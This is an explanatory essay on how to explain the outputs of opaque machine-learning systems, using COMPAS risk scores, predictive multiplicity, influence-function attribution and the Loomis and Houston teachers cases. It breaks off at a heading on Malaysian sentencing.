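# Explaining the decisions of opaque machine-learning systems in sentencing, power-grid control and other high-stakes settings

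## What is someone asking for when they ask a machine why?

Machine-learning models now contribute to decisions that people used to make without them. A court may consult a risk score, a number or category that ranks a person by the predicted chance of a future event such as rearrest. Engineers have trained controllers that use the state of a power grid to select a switching action. Some of these models are opaque, meaning that no person can trace a given output back to grounds they understand, because the owner keeps the model secret, the model is too complex, or both. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers work on how to explain such outputs, and much of their disagreement comes from using "why" for different requests.

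The physicist Max Tegmark has used both sentencing and power-grid control as examples. The notice for his short Big Think video, *Can We Ever Trust Man-Made AI?*, describes a "Robojudge" that hands down a ten-year prison term and gives only the reason "I've been fed data and this is what I compute". The notice is undated, but it advertises Tegmark's book, which came out in August 2017, so the video probably dates from that year or soon after.

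In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) grants that automated judges might be cheaper, faster and less biased than human ones, but asks whether convicted defendants are entitled to more explanation than that the system learned from a lot of data "and this is what it decided". In a Science Friday radio interview on 25 August 2017, *What Would An A.I.-Influenced Society Look Like In 10,000 Years?* (2017), he remarked that a computer crash is a lot less fun when the computer runs the electric grid. If a learned controller failed there, its makers might have only a similar explanation to offer, that they had trained it and it had worked until then.

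Tegmark wants understanding for different purposes in the two settings. He asks whether people will follow the robojudge's reasoning well enough to respect its judgment. In an interview that Davey (2017) published as *Transcript*, he said of powerful technology in general that you have to understand it so you can trust it. Respect concerns the affected person, the one on whom a decision falls, while trust concerns the operator, a trained person responsible for a system who acts on the model's output, overrides it or supervises it. Legal scholars have mostly had the affected person in mind, as Katherine Strandburg complains in an essay in the *Columbia Law Review*. She argues that explanations matter just as much to people other than the subject of the decision.

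### What the developers of a learned model write, and what they don't

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the rules. England and Wales have used a risk score based on such rules since the late 1990s, as part of the Offender Assessment System (OASys). Freiberger (2024), in *AI be the judge*, describes it as an old-fashioned list of instructions that a human could also follow. When software like this fails, engineers can find the faulty instruction and point to it. One such failure was part of the blackout of 14 August 2003, which cut power to about 55 million people in the United States and Canada. Tegmark recounts that a software bug had stopped an alarm system in an Ohio control room from alerting the operators.

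The developers of a learned model write something else. They pick a general formula with adjustable numbers in it, the parameters. They collect examples, and they choose an objective, which measures how badly the formula's outputs miss the recorded outcomes. Then they run a procedure that changes the parameters, a little at a time, so as to make the objective smaller. Write $f_\theta$ for the formula with parameters $\theta$, $x_i$ for the facts of the $i$-th past case, $y_i$ for its outcome and $L$ for the penalty for a miss. Training searches for the $\theta$ that minimises

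$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L\big(f_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big)$$

Developers usually freeze the parameters after that, and the output for a new case $x$ is $f_\theta(x)$. A learned controller, by contrast, usually has no file of right answers to learn from. Its developers define a reward (say, a point for every minute in which the simulated grid stays within its limits) and let it act in a simulator, and training shifts the parameters towards actions that earned more reward.

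*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, published by the American newsroom ProPublica in May 2016, contains, for example, a small model fitted to 6,172 defendants. It estimates the chance that COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, will rate a defendant medium or high risk rather than low. The calculation starts from −1.526, adds 0.269 for each prior offence and 1.308 if the defendant is under 25, and continues in the same way, using twelve numbers in all. A standard formula, the logistic function, then turns the total into a probability. For a white man between 25 and 45 who faces a felony charge and has no priors and no later arrest, the probability is 18 percent. With five priors it is 45 percent, and if he is also under 25 it is 76 percent.

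The value 0.269 came from the data and the objective, not from a journalist's choice, and the parameters of the largest neural networks arise the same way. But anyone with a calculator can check every step of this small model, so learned parameters alone don't make a model opaque. A deep network, which passes its inputs through many layers of learned parameters, can have millions or billions of them, and typically no single one corresponds to anything like "prior offences". In Freiberger's easy case, armed robbery always drew ten years in the past sentences, so the model would propose ten years for the next armed robber, but real patterns can be too complex for anyone to see.

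### Secrecy, unfamiliarity and scale

People call a system a "black box" for several unrelated reasons. *How the machine 'thinks'* (Burrell, 2016) separates them, which is useful mainly because each kind of opacity needs a different remedy.

Some systems are opaque because companies and governments deliberately keep them secret. Disclosure solves this, whether through a court order, a contract term or an auditor with access. Other systems are open to inspection, but only people trained in code or statistics can read them. Such a model is opaque to an untrained defendant but not to an expert who can trace its outputs, so the defendant needs an expert witness and the model doesn't have to change. A third kind of opacity comes from scale and from the way machine learning works. An optimisation procedure sets the model's parameters without regard to whether people can understand them, and the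 model combines so many inputs through so many parameters that even a trained person with complete access can't find a reason they can follow.

Removing one kind of opacity does not remove the others. If a company published every parameter of a deep network, a defendant's expert still couldn't tell from the numbers why it reached its decision. Better methods for explaining neural networks won't help with a formula that its owner refuses to release. A utility that trains its own grid controller has full access to it and employs people who can read the code, so if its engineers can't say why the controller opened a line, the obstacle is scale. A defendant may well face all three kinds at once.

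### COMPAS and the Broward County records

The American argument over risk scores has mostly been about COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now Equivant. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, its core scores derive from 137 questions that defendants answer or officials fill in from criminal records. The software converts the answers into scores from 1 to 10, labeled "low" (1 to 4), "medium" (5 to 7) or "high" (8 to 10). Defendants awaiting trial in Broward County, Florida, each received at least three scores, for the risk of recidivism, violence and failure to appear in court. Courts elsewhere have consulted COMPAS at sentencing, including a Wisconsin court that then sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison. Northpointe gave ProPublica the basics of the formula, which includes education level and whether the defendant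 has a job, but withheld the specific calculations as proprietary.

So COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret. As far as outsiders can tell, it could be a weighted sum of answers not much longer than ProPublica's twelve numbers, rather than a deep network, and the defendant would be just as unable to inspect it. People often cite COMPAS as the standard example of an inscrutable AI, but this is a mistake, because we can learn little from COMPAS about models whose size makes them opaque.

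Outsiders do have a set of records. ProPublica used a public records request to obtain the COMPAS scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. The county uses COMPAS mainly to decide whom to release before trial, so the journalists dropped scores from parole, probation and other stages, which left 11,757 people. They matched these people by name and date of birth to county criminal records up to 1 April 2016. For their main comparison of errors, they kept the 7,214 people with two years of follow-up. ProPublica's *Data and analysis for 'Machine Bias'* provides public data on criminal history, jail and prison time, demographics and COMPAS scores. *Predicting Crime* describes the two-year file as having one row for each defendant and 53 columns.

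ProPublica collected this data to test COMPAS for racial bias. Among defendants with no new arrest in two years, COMPAS had rated 45 percent of black defendants medium or high risk, compared with 23 percent of white defendants. Northpointe disputed the analysis. The dispute drew many researchers into the field, and *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) credits the investigation with propelling research on algorithmic fairness. Many later studies of risk scores and their explanations use the same data.

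Its limits therefore carry over into those studies. "Recidivism" in the file means a new arrest, which is not the same as a new crime. In a random sample of 400 cases, the journalists found that 3.75 percent had the wrong criminal record attached because of misspelt names or mistaken birth dates. The people in the file were awaiting trial, although the debate is often about sentencing. The file contains neither the answers to the 137 questions nor the formula, so everyone who works with it can only infer how COMPAS calculates its scores.

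One input to ProPublica's twelve-number model is whether police arrested the defendant again in the two years after the score. COMPAS can't have used that information, because those two years hadn't happened yet. So the model can't be how COMPAS calculated any of the scores, though it may describe quite well who tends to get high ones.

### Cause, justification and responsibility

Suppose COMPAS gives a defendant a risk score of 8, the judge denies release, and the defendant asks why. He could be asking what produced the score, such as his record, his age, his lack of a job, or another man's convictions entered under his name. The answer would be an explanation, which is a factual claim about what led the model to a given output and can therefore be false.

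He could instead be asking why it's right to hold him. This calls for a justification, which is an account of why the decision is right or permissible by standards he can examine. Suppose the company shows him that his unemployment raised the score from 6 to 8. He now has an accurate explanation and, quite possibly, a stronger grievance, because he can dispute whether a court should keep someone in jail for being out of work. A judge, on the other hand, might defend the detention by citing the seriousness of the charge, which could be a good justification but wouldn't explain the 8.

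Or he wants to know who is accountable for it. Northpointe supplied a number, the county bought the software, an official typed in the answers, and the judge signed the order. If the number was wrong, each of them can blame another. Neither a full account of the calculation nor a sound legal argument settles which of them must hear his objection and can undo the result.

The same requests come up in a control room. Suppose a learned controller advises an operator to disconnect a transmission line that looks healthy. If she asks what caused the advice, she is probably worried about a faulty sensor or a situation unlike anything in the simulator. If she asks for a justification, she wants to know whether the remaining lines can carry the power and whether the operating rules permit the switch. She can check some of this herself with a separate simulation of the grid, which can support the action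 even if nobody knows how the controller came up with it. The defendant is in a much worse position, because no such calculation shows that it's right to jail someone. Before acting, the operator will also want to know whether she, the utility that approved the controller or the firm that trained it would be blamed for a blackout.

The defendant and the operator also ask at different times. The defendant asks after the decision and needs grounds to accept or contest it. The operator usually asks beforehand, perhaps with only minutes to spare, and needs grounds to act or refuse. If the grid fails anyway, she and everyone else will ask again afterwards, and the causal question will then be far more pressing because the utility has to know what to repair.

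All this suggests three tests for any answer to "why":

- **Is it faithful?** A faithful explanation describes what in fact drove the model's output, whether or not it sounds plausible. ProPublica's twelve numbers would fail if someone offered them to a defendant as the reason for his score.
- **Does it bear on justification?** The answer should give the recipient something to hold up against a standard, such as a rule of law or the safe limit of a line.
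- **Can the recipient do something with it?** A defendant might correct a record or file an appeal. An operator might carry out the switch, refuse it or ask for another calculation, provided that the answer reaches her in time.

An answer can pass some of these tests and fail others. A printout of every parameter in a deep network is as faithful as an answer can be, but neither the defendant nor the operator can use it. A fluent paragraph about the defendant's unstable life might bear on whether to hold him, and his lawyer could argue with it, but it may have nothing to do with how the software computed the 8. I think an unfaithful paragraph is more worrying than the printout, if only because people can see that the printout is useless but can't detect the paragraph's unfaithfulness by reading it.

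## Why is "it was trained on data" a poor answer?

Tegmark imagines a robojudge that sentences a defendant to ten years and gives only one reason, that it was fed data. The reason is true. But suppose the same system gives the next defendant two years. The two sentences are $f_\theta(x_1)$ and $f_\theta(x_2)$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the facts of the two cases and the parameters $\theta$ hold everything the system took from its training data. Since $\theta$ is the same in both calculations, the data alone can't explain the eight-year difference. The explanation must involve some difference between $x_1$ and $x_2$, but the robojudge's answer doesn't mention the facts of either case.

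"It was trained on data" explains how a model came to exist, not why it gave a particular output. Similarly, a judge's law degree doesn't explain why she imposed a ten-year sentence, even though she couldn't have become a judge without it. The answer is also equally true when the model makes a mistake. If a clerk entered another man's convictions into a defendant's file, a sentencing system could give the same reason for the wrong sentence. Some people may accept that reason, but a defendant couldn't base an appeal on it. Likewise, telling a grid operator that a controller learned from simulated grids doesn't help her distinguish its good switching orders from its bad ones, because it is true of both.

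Training data often don't determine what a system's output should be. "It was trained on data" could be defended as shorthand only if they did, because a fuller answer would then just describe the pattern in the data that leads to a ten-year sentence.

### Equally good models that disagree about the same person

*Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, Calmon and Ustun, 2019) uses the term predictive multiplicity for a problem where several models perform almost equally well but make conflicting predictions. Its toy example has 100 data points, which we can imagine as people described by two yes-or-no facts, such as whether they are under 25 and whether they have a prior conviction. There are 25 people for each combination. Police later rearrested everyone for whom exactly one of the facts was true, and nobody else. A simple points rule adds up points for the facts and predicts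 rearrest above a threshold. The best such rules get 75 people right, and there are four of them, each wrong about a different group of 25. Any two of them disagree about 50 people, and nothing in the data favours one rule over the others.

To measure this in real data, Marx and colleagues start from a baseline model $h_0$, the most accurate one of its type, and collect every model of that type whose error rate is at most $\epsilon$ higher. Call this set $S_\epsilon$. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that would change if the developers swapped the baseline for one other model in the set:

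$$\alpha_\epsilon=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)],\qquad \delta_\epsilon=\max_{h\in S_\epsilon}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

In the toy example ambiguity is 100 percent and discrepancy is 50 percent.

They then used ProPublica's Broward County records, after balancing the numbers of people with and without a new arrest. The best linear model was wrong about 32.7 percent of the people it learned from and 33.4 percent of those held back for testing. Among models at most one percentage point worse, discrepancy was 17 percent and ambiguity was 44 percent, meaning that the prediction for that share of people depended on which of several nearly equal models the developers picked. Across eight American datasets on rearrest and failure to appear in court, ambiguity ranged from 4 to 53 percent. It also differed greatly between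 some groups. For violent rearrest in the Broward data, it was 72.9 percent for African-Americans and 37.2 percent for white defendants.

The explanations conflict too. For one person in the file, the baseline model predicted rearrest and a rival model with the same error rates predicted no rearrest. Being 25 or younger adds 0.5 points in the baseline and 10.3 in the rival. A young defendant could therefore be told accurately that his age hardly mattered, or that it mattered a great deal, depending on a choice of model that had nothing to do with him.

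Models can disagree this much because rearrest is so hard to predict. Two models can only disagree about a person if one of them is wrong, so discrepancy can't exceed the sum of their error rates, which is at most $2\hat{R}(h_0)+\epsilon$, where $\hat{R}(h_0)$ is the baseline's error rate. With a baseline error of 32.7 percent, they could disagree about nearly two thirds of the people in the file. Adding a second criterion doesn't necessarily narrow the choice to one model. When Marx and colleagues also asked for similar accuracy across ethnic groups, they still found 102 models within one percent of the best.

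Risk scores have the same problem as yes-or-no predictions, but it is distributed differently across groups. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) gives an ambiguity for rearrest risk of 39 percent for African-Americans, 49 percent for white people and 98 percent for Hispanics. Which group's predictions are most arbitrary therefore depends on the outcome and on how one measures it. Arbitrariness can also arise without any deliberate choice by the developers. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that some patients' diagnoses depended on the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of a training run.

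The most reassuring evidence comes from RisCanvi, a risk assessment system that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) studied the system and fitted 78 short scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error gaps between groups. Two models drawn at random agreed about a random prisoner 91 percent of the time, even though the models weighted the inputs quite differently. All 78 agreed on about 70 percent of prisoners, and most of the rest were close to the threshold.

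That result is better than the Broward one, and Singh and Castillo suggest that their extra requirements, such as the rule that progress in rehabilitation must never raise a score, may have reduced the number of models that qualified. But their 78 models are only a sample, so the 30 percent of Catalan prisoners with conflicting predictions is probably a minimum. When Marx and colleagues sampled the Broward problem by fitting 1,100 standard models, they found an ambiguity of only 10 percent, whereas an exhaustive search found 44 percent.

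Singh and Castillo propose giving each prisoner the lowest score that any of the models produces, on the old principle that doubt favours the defendant. They describe this as a built-in appeal. Compared with single models of the same kind, this method cut the share of people wrongly flagged as future recidivists from 43 to 28 percent. But it also raised the share of actual recidivists whom the tool missed from 17 to 31 percent, which increases the risk to the public.

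A conflicting score doesn't always change the decision, since a judge or parole board may ignore it. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) points out that researchers have generally not tested whether conflicting scores change what officials decide. Its field experiment in college admissions randomly assigns which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees.

### Tracing an output back to past cases

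The robojudge's answer would be better if it specified which data influenced the decision. Training-data attribution aims to do this by estimating how a model's output would change if its developers removed a training example or gave it a different weight. The direct method is to delete one past case, retrain the model, compare the outputs and repeat this for every case in the training data, but that would take far too long for most models.

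Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from the statistics of the 1970s and 1980s. Instead of deleting a past case $z$, they ask what would happen if it counted very slightly more in training. The influence of $z$ on the loss for a new case is a product of three terms:

$$\text{influence}=-\,g_{\text{new}}^{\top}\,H^{-1}\,g_{\text{past}}$$

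The rightmost term, $g_{\text{past}}$, is the gradient of the loss on the past case. It measures how hard that case pulls on the trained parameters $\hat\theta$, and in which direction. A case that the model fits perfectly has no pull, while an outlier has a lot. The Hessian $H$ describes how steeply the average training loss rises as the parameters move away from $\hat\theta$, or roughly how firmly the whole file holds them in place. Its inverse gives a case more influence if it pulls in a direction where that loss rises slowly. The term $g_{\text{new}}$, the same gradient for the new case, converts the shift in parameters into a change in the new case's loss. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Deleting a case from a file of $n$ changes its weight by $-1/n$, so multiplying the influence by $-1/n$ estimates the effect of deletion.

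Suppose a robojudge multiplies the severity of an offence, 1 or 2, by a number $\theta$ to get a sentence in years. It learned $\theta$ from eight past cases with squared-error loss, $L=\tfrac12(y-\theta x)^2$, where $x$ is the severity and $y$ the sentence. The best fit is $\hat\theta=5$, so a new defendant whose offence has severity 2 gets ten years. The Hessian is the average of $x^2$, which is 2.5. One past case had severity 2 and a 13-year sentence, so its gradient is $(5\cdot 2-13)\cdot 2=-6$. Deleting that case should change $\theta$ by $\tfrac18\cdot\tfrac{1}{2.5}\cdot(-6)=-0.3$, which would shorten the new defendant's sentence by 0.6 years.

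| Past cases | Severity | Sentence | Estimated change to the new sentence if one is deleted | Change after actual retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 1 | 5 years | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 2 | 9 years | +0.2 years | +0.25 years |
| One | 2 | 13 years | −0.6 years | −0.75 years |

The estimates rank the cases correctly but are slightly too small, because one case out of eight is a large share of the data. With thousands of cases, the gap mostly disappears. Koh and Liang compared estimates with actual retraining for a simple model trained on 55,000 images to recognize digits, and the two matched closely. For a small neural network, which doesn't meet the formula's assumptions, the correlation was still 0.86.

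### How well attribution works on large models

The shortcut became unreliable with larger networks. The usual test is to remove many random subsets of the training data, retrain on what remains each time and check whether the method ranked the resulting outputs correctly. A score of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means no better than guessing. In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with two billion parameters, and removed random one percent subsets of the fine-tuning data. The established methods did no better than chance, while Ilyas and Engstrom's own method scored 0.97. It works backwards through every step of the training run and adds up how each example affected the final result, so it computes the influence exactly, whereas the older methods approximate it.

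Explaining a single output this accurately takes three to five times as much computation as training the model, and the method only works for training procedures in which small changes to the data have smooth effects. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, tried to share the computation among many outputs. On a language model with 92 million parameters, exact influence scored 0.995. With only 50 backward passes for 500 outputs, their best method scored 0.39, and with 100 passes it scored 0.55. They attributed outputs only to the 2,048 fine-tuning examples, not to the much larger body of text the model had first learned from.

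The effect of removing a random subset is also easier to detect than the effect of removing one person's record. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that a small network's outputs looked almost the same whichever single example the researchers left out, and that a difference emerged only in averages over a very large number of training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes plans for 2,550 training runs to check the removal of just 50 examples from a set of 1,024 text sequences. The problem gets worse with scale because each data point contributes less as the training set grows, as *Toward Efficient Influence Function* (2025) notes after tests on models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

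Attribution does better when a few training examples account for most of the effect. The benchmark *DATE-LM* (2025) plants false facts in the training data, for instance by replacing Italy with Canada. Deleting the ten top-ranked examples for each planted entity and retraining made the model repeat the falsehoods less often. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) reports that deleting the 20 to 100 examples its method ranked highest hurt the model more than deleting those chosen by rival methods, though it tried this on only four outputs. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes tests of whether a method predicts the results of retraining from tests of whether it retrieves the examples that support a known fact, and a method can do well on one kind of test without doing well on the other.

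Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are usually random. Ilyas and Engstrom show that no method can attribute this variation to the data. They avoid this problem by fixing the random choices and explaining one specific model. That is the right approach for a defendant, since only one model scored him, but an honest explanation of his score might then include the random seed.

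These problems mostly don't affect today's risk scores. RisCanvi, for example, is a logistic regression with 43 inputs, and influence functions are accurate and take little compute for models of that kind. But people can also read such models without influence functions, so the method is less needed there.

### What a defendant could do with a list of past cases

If the defendant got a list of the past cases that did most to raise his score, he could check it for mistakes. If the 13-year sentence in the table turned out to be a clerical error for nine years, correcting it would cut his own sentence from 10 years to 9.2. Such an error is plausible, given the mismatched criminal records in ProPublica's own file. Koh and Liang tested this use on a spam filter after deliberately mislabelling 10 percent of the emails. They found the wrong labels faster by starting with the most influential emails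 than by checking at random or starting with those that the filter fitted worst.

A defendant could also look for training cases that have little to do with him. Koh and Liang trained a model to predict hospital readmission from the records of about 20,000 diabetic patients, after removing all but four of the children. Three of those four had been readmitted, and the model made wrong predictions for many other children. Inspecting the learned weights didn't reveal the problem, because 14 of the 127 inputs had larger weights than the one for being a child. The influence scores revealed it, because each of the four children had 30 to 40 times as much influence as the next patient. A defendant whose score depends largely on a handful of people from another county, or on sentences under a repealed law, would have a real argument against it.

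In most cases, though, the list would disappoint him. It might contain thousands of people who each moved his score by a tiny amount, and privacy rules could keep him from seeing their files. The list somewhat resembles a list of precedents, but a lawyer can distinguish a precedent by arguing that its reasons don't apply to her client. She can't do that with an influential training case, because it comes with no reasons, only a record of how far it moved the parameters. Even a flawless list wouldn't explain why other people's conduct should count against him.

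### Is it fair to judge one person by a group?

Legal philosophers have argued about this question for decades, mostly with examples that don't involve computers. L. Jonathan Cohen gave a famous one in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977). A rodeo has 1,000 spectators, but only 499 paid. There were no tickets, and the organiser sues one spectator, picked at random, for the price of admission. The chance that he didn't pay is 50.1 percent, and a civil court normally asks only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Yet almost everyone feels the organiser should lose. If he could win against this man, he could win against all 1,000, including the 499 who paid.

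Judith Jarvis Thomson argued in *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (1986) that the problem with the head count is that it has no causal connection with what this man did. The count would be the same if he had paid. Testimony from a witness who saw him climb the fence would be different, because his climbing caused what she saw. Risk scores seem open to the same objection, since two men who give identical answers to the questionnaire can receive identical scores even though one of them will never offend again.

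The usual reply is that all judgment about individuals relies on generalisations, as Frederick Schauer argues in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). A court believes the witness at the fence because people with good eyesight and a clear view are usually right. A judge who expects a man with six burglary convictions to commit another burglary is generalising from other burglars, probably less carefully than a model would. Singh and Castillo cite evidence that laypeople and experts tend to overestimate the risk of recidivism.

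The reply seems right about predictions. Nobody can have causal evidence of a crime that hasn't happened, so a legal system that uses forecasts has to accept generalisations. Spanish law, for instance, requires a "probability judgment" about a prisoner's future behaviour in the final report before release. The reply is much weaker when a sentence is meant to reflect what the defendant deserves for a past act, because how often similar people get arrested doesn't affect what this defendant deserves. People also dispute whether a good enough forecasting record could make up for missing reasons.

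The reply also assumes that the generalisation has been stated. The judge can state hers, and the burglar's lawyer can answer that his client was an addict at the time of all six burglaries and has since recovered. "It was trained on data" implies that there is a generalisation without identifying it. Predictive multiplicity is a further problem, because a defendant's estimated probability of rearrest may depend on which of many equally good models the developers chose, whereas everyone at the rodeo agrees on the 50.1 percent.

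### What the answer can properly contain

"It was trained on data" can still begin a useful answer if the rest of the answer describes the data. The recipient should learn where the cases came from, what period they cover, what the labels mean and how the model performed on people who were not in the training data.

The labels matter most, because they determine what the model predicts. Singh and Castillo note that COMPAS and OASys use new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. But police arrest some innocent people, miss many offenders, and watch some groups more closely than others. Suppose that 40 percent of people reoffend in each of two neighbourhoods, and that police arrest half of the reoffenders in one and three quarters in the other. The recorded rearrest rates will be 20 and 30 percent. A model that learned these rates perfectly would rate people in the more heavily policed neighbourhood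 as 50 percent more likely to reoffend, and it would appear accurate when tested against the same arrest records.

RisCanvi uses a stricter label. A released prisoner counts as a recidivist only if he goes back to prison for a crime committed within five years of release. Returning to prison isn't enough, because courts are slow and he may be serving time for something he did before his first sentence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program and refined it until its labels matched those of researchers at the Catalan justice department. This label, too, leaves out unsolved crimes and crimes that didn't lead to prison. It also means the model is based on old cases, since nobody can confirm that a person stayed out for five years until the five years are over. The test group was 1,881 people released in 2019, whose outcomes became final only in 2024.

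Validation results need similar care. In that group, the existing RisCanvi model was right about 71.5 percent of the time. Only 29 percent of the group were recidivists, so a model that predicted "no" for everyone would have been right 71 percent of the time. RisCanvi missed 84.3 percent of the recidivists. An affected person should therefore see the false-positive and false-negative rates, for people like him if possible, as well as the overall accuracy.

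Marx and colleagues want developers to report predictive multiplicity as routinely as they report test error. In Catalonia, that could mean telling a prisoner how many of the 78 models put him above the threshold. This number would differ from one prisoner to the next, unlike everything else in the statement.

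## What explanation does the law require?

A person's legal right to an explanation depends on the jurisdiction and on who used the model. The cases so far have concerned a prison sentence, teachers' jobs and a phone contract. The person in the phone-contract case won the fullest right to an explanation, despite having the least at stake.

### A sentence that mentioned the score

Prosecutors in Wisconsin accused Eric Loomis of driving the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it and pleaded guilty only to trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Under the plea deal, the prosecution dropped three other, more serious charges, but the judge could still consider them. Officials then wrote a report for his sentencing hearing and attached his COMPAS results, which put him at high risk on all three scales.

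The report also contained a warning that risk scores are not meant to determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The prosecutor asked the judge to use them anyway. The judge told Loomis that COMPAS had identified him as a high risk to the community. He ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk tools, which suggested that Loomis was "extremely high risk to re-offend". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five under supervision.

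Loomis asked for a new hearing, and his case reached the Supreme Court of Wisconsin. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the court considered three claims about due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. Loomis claimed a right to be sentenced on accurate information, but he couldn't check its accuracy because Northpointe treated the formula as a trade secret. He also claimed a right to an individual sentence rather than one based on group data, and a right not to have his gender count against him.

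Loomis based his accuracy claim on *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence based partly on information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin justices thought Loomis was better off than Gardner because he had the same printout as the judge. It listed 21 questions with his answers, such as twelve previous arrests and at least five returns to custody while on parole. He could have corrected a wrong answer or argued that other facts showed the score was too high.

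Loomis could check the facts of his case, $x$, but not the formula, $f_\theta$, that turned them into a score. Checking the facts can reveal another man's convictions in the file, but it can't show a defendant whether the software gives one of his correct answers far too much weight. Loomis also couldn't tell whom the software compared him with. His expert witness, David Thompson, testified that the sentencing court didn't know whether the comparison group came from Wisconsin, New York or California.

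Secrecy also hampered the argument about gender. Loomis thought COMPAS treated being male as a risk factor. The state thought it assessed men and women in the same way and then compared each person with a group of the same gender. Neither side could show that it was right. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin did not know how COMPAS used gender, but accepted its use because men reoffend more often than women and a tool that ignored this would misclassify both.

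The objection about group data had more success. The justices agreed that COMPAS can identify groups of high-risk offenders but not a particular high-risk person, and that a sentence determined by the score would raise a due-process problem. They cited the state corrections department's explanation that a young, unemployed offender with an early first arrest and a record of failing under supervision will score medium or high for violence even if he has never been violent. Their solution was for judges to weigh the score with everything else and disregard it where it doesn't fit. The department expected its staff to disagree with the tool in about 10 percent of cases.

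### Considering a score without relying on it

Loomis lost. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin held that judges may consider COMPAS at sentencing, within limits. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, and it may not be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. They must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence. Any presentence report that includes COMPAS results must list these limits and should give the judge five written cautions:

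- Northpointe has invoked trade secrecy to avoid disclosing how the software weighs factors and determines scores.
- The scores use group data, so they can't identify a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised the question of whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk.
- COMPAS compares defendants with a national sample, and nobody has yet validated it on people from Wisconsin. Such tools also need constant monitoring and adjustment as populations change.
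- Northpointe developed COMPAS to help corrections officials with treatment, supervision and parole, not to help judges with sentencing.

These cautions may well make a judge more sceptical, but they are the same in every defendant's report. Like "it was trained on data", they can't explain why one defendant got an 8 and another got a 3.

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result but thought her colleagues had been careless with the words "consider" and "rely". She wrote that considering a score means observing it and weighing it along with other factors, while relying on it means depending on it. In her view, judges may consider COMPAS, but relying on it for the sentence would violate due process.

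The distinction is sensible, but it's hard to check which of the two a judge has done. In Loomis's case, the main evidence was the sentencing judge's statement at a later hearing that he would have imposed exactly the same sentence without the score. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin concluded that the judge had given it "little or no weight", although he had listed the risk tools among his reasons for refusing probation. The judge may have been right, but he couldn't repeat the hearing without having seen the score, and Loomis had no way to test his claim.

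The judge also said that he had used COMPAS to corroborate his findings. But the score was not fully independent evidence. According to Northpointe's own guide, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history, which the judge had already weighed. If a man's twelve arrests persuade the judge that he is dangerous, and the same arrests produce a high score, the score adds less than it seems to, and nobody in court could say how much less without the formula.

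Justice Shirley Abrahamson joined the majority but also wanted sentencing judges to discuss the tool's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, so that defendants and appeal courts could examine their reasoning. She disclosed that the justices had repeatedly asked the lawyers on both sides how COMPAS works and had received few answers. Northpointe had offered to file a brief about its product, and the court had refused without comment. Abrahamson called the refusal a mistake, since "the court needed all the help it could get".

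In June 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear Loomis's appeal. The federal government's lawyers, whose view the Court had requested, had advised against taking the case. This was not a ruling on the merits, so the Wisconsin decision binds only Wisconsin courts.

### The Houston teachers

A few weeks earlier, a federal trial court in Texas had taken a stricter view of secret scoring. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), teachers challenged scores meant to measure how much each teacher had improved pupils' test results. The software company SAS calculated the scores with a statistical model and kept the details secret. The district used the scores to decide whom to dismiss but didn't verify them. The teachers' expert, who had limited access to the system, couldn't reproduce them.

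The district conceded that mistakes in the data or the code could produce a wrong score, but it was reluctant to correct individual scores because the model calculated them together and a new run could change every other teacher's score. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith found that the teachers had no meaningful way to make sure their scores were right, and he let their procedural due-process claim go to trial. He didn't think SAS had to publish its code. In his view, if a public agency's policy of making such decisions with secret algorithms is incompatible with due process, the proper remedy is to overturn the policy without making the company disclose its secrets.

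The district settled later in 2017 and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers for as long as nobody could verify them. Because the case never went to trial, the ruling is weaker authority than *Loomis*. Smith decided only that the teachers had a claim worth trying, he rejected some of their other constitutional claims, and his ruling binds no other court.

The two courts could disagree partly because the score played a different role in each case. The Houston district could end a teacher's career largely because of a score, whereas the Wisconsin judge had other grounds for his sentence and said they were sufficient. The courts also disagreed about what a person needs in order to check a score. In Wisconsin it was enough that Loomis could read his answers, while in Houston the teachers had to be able to check the calculation as well. The Houston view seems right to me, because a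 formula can be wrong or wrongly programmed even if every input is correct. It's odd that American law has come closer to protecting a teacher's job from such errors than a defendant's liberty.

### Recommended sentences in Sabah and Sarawak

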